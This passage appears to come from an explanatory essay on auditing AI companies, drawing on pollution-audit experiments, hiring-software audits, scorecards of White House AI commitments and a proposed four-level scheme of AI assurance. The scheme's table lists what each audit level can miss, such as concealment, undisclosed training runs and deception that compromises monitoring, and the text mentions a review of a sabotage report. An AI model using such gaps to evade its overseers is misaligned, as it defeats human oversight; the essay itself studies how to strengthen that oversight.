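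The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore truthfully report a large improvement even if Responsible Care had contributed nothing to it. An AI company that credits its internal audits for a safer product faces the same problem, because better models or outside pressure might have made the product safer anyway.

American nuclear plants offer a more hopeful example. Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also assesses its own members, and the scholar Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It twice showed its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders. They also point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition.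 There are also few frontier AI developers, but they compete intensely.

### Auditors whom the company hires

The studies of the Audit Policy and Responsible Care concern companies that check themselves, but the strongest experiment on auditing concerns outside auditors whom companies hire. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to have an auditor measure their pollution three times a year and send the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average. At most plants, taking and analysing the required samples would have cost more than that, so auditors presumably made up some of the readings.

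The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a stricter system over two years. Of the 473 plants in the experiment, 233 came under the new system, according to 3ie, one of the study's funders. It made four changes:

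- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, with a 20 percent chance of a check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the changed incentives rather than from better auditors.

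Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual variation between readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. The results might also have been weaker if the regulator had been unable to fine or close plants. The experiment didn't include in-house auditors, who may be under even more pressure because they depend on the company for their whole salary. An AI company could adopt at least one of the changes by having a second team, chosen by the board, repeat a random fifth of its safety tests without warning.

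Other research also suggests that payment and familiarity make auditors more lenient. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues describe an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before. They also cite evidence that car owners avoid emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, and that stations with more opportunities to sell customers other services pass more cars that should fail.

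Familiarity with a company's systems can also help an auditor find problems that a newcomer would miss. This may be why the evidence for making auditors rotate is mixed. One study of accounting firms found few benefits from replacing the partner in charge of an audit, although clients corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change. An AI company's own auditors are the most familiar with its systems and usually do not rotate, so they could benefit from having an outsider review some of their work.

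Customers may have more influence than hired auditors because they can stop buying. Toffel and Short describe a US government initiative in the 1990s that encouraged clothing brands to monitor their suppliers in Los Angeles. The monitoring was erratic, but a later study found that monitored suppliers broke minimum-wage rules less often and less seriously. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system could carry out similar second-party audits if its contract gave it enough access.

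### When an outside audit amounts to a self-audit

Raji, Xu and colleagues argue that an outside audit may work just like an internal one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and has few obligations afterwards. They give two examples from the hiring industry.

HireVue sells software that assesses job candidates from recorded video interviews. It hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its assessments and announced in January 2021 that the audit had found the assessment worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. HireVue had set the scope, publicised the results and required readers of the report to accept a confidentiality agreement first. Critics objected that the announcement made a narrow audit sound like approval of HireVue's products in general.

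HireVue also announced that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces, saying its own research had found that facial analysis added little to what the software could learn from their words. But campaigners had already complained about the software to the US Federal Trade Commission, so outside pressure may also have influenced the decision.

Pymetrics, which assessed candidates with computer games, was more open. It paid Northeastern University for an audit and gave the researchers access to its source code. They checked whether the company's software enforced the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. They concluded that it did, and published their methods and findings.

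Raji, Xu and colleagues object that this "cooperative audit" let Pymetrics help choose the questions. The company and the auditors maintained that the researchers were free to publish an unfavourable result. That freedom made the findings more credible but did not broaden the audit's scope, which excluded whether doing well at the games predicted doing well at the job. A rejected candidate might have considered that question more important.

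### What AI companies did after promising

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous behaviour, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and reporting models' limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company from documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on about 76 percent, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

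The 16 companies averaged about 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, Anthropic scored 80, Google 77 and Apple 13. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all the risks named in the commitments. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust-and-safety teams adequate resources or authority.

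Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 scores of zero. A zero means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so a company with excellent security could receive one by keeping its methods secret. Some of the companies also developed few models of their own. The highest average, 92 percent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that made neither automatically got full marks.

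Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't show whether the promises changed how the companies behaved. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without making promises to the White House. The scores also measure disclosure, and a company that discloses more does not necessarily cause less harm.

To find out whether internal audits prevent incidents, researchers would need to know which products companies had audited, how many people used them and how often they caused harm. They would also need the same information about similar unaudited products. Companies seldom publish this information, and they may audit their riskiest products first, which would make auditing look harmful.

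Cases such as Amazon's recruiting tool and Twitter's photo-cropping software show that an internal check can change a decision. But nobody can count the cases in which managers read a similar finding and launched the product anyway. Outsiders can more easily follow the effects of a published audit. *Actionable Auditing*, for example, re-tested the companies named in *Gender Shades*.

### Audit-washing, and the case for imperfect audits

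An audit can make matters worse by giving people false confidence in an inadequate system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, calls this "audit washing." It can happen even with an honest auditor if the standard is badly designed. For example, the paper cites research suggesting that New York City's hiring-tool audits can meet the legal requirements without fully assessing bias.

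King and Lenox describe a similar danger, which they call a "smoke screen", in the chemical industry. Without a shared code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once all members adopt the same code, a careless company looks much like a careful one. After an accident, the careless company can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

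A defender of internal audits could reply that even a weak one leaves records and trains people to investigate, and that outsiders can use both later. FDA inspectors, for example, found years of foam tests in Philips's files. Responsible Care began to move towards outside verification after industry leaders admitted that its results were disappointing.

This argument supports keeping thorough records more strongly than it supports advertising that an audit took place. The benefits depend on outsiders eventually seeing the records, but the false assurance begins when the company announces the audit. A company can avoid most of that false assurance by stating what its audit did not examine and who paid for it. Governments would also have to avoid using voluntary audits as a reason to postpone stronger checks.

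### What outside verification adds

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an outside audit of a frontier developer deserves. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in policies and safeguards | Abilities that are hard to elicit; differences between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
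| 2, moderate | Months at least; deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, and interviews across the company | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
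| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer reports that its new model can't help with novel cyberattacks. At the first level, auditors could test the model for three weeks and report that they found no such ability. At the second, they could rerun some of the company's own tests and check whether managers followed the release procedure. They would also confirm that customers were using the model they tested. At the third, they could check the company's use of computing power for signs of another large, undisclosed model.

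Auditors can also assess one product correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The higher levels therefore cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

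The rules on independence also become stricter. Auditors at the first level mainly have to disclose conflicts of interest, while at the third level someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, as in the Gujarat experiment.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level could be achieved immediately. They expected the second to be possible by mid-2026 and the third and fourth to need years of work or heavy investment. They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, which could benefit from more demand for audits. The levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that companies audited at higher levels cause less harm.

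Developers already accept some outside checks. By December 2025, the British and American government institutes that test models before release had sometimes seen the models' written reasoning. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level-one audits. Outside experts had reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its gpt-oss models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's systems.

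Most of these checks covered a model at a single point in time, under a private contract, and included little about how the company was run. Anthropic's 2026 agreement with METR could go further. But participation remains largely voluntary, and evaluators still depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.
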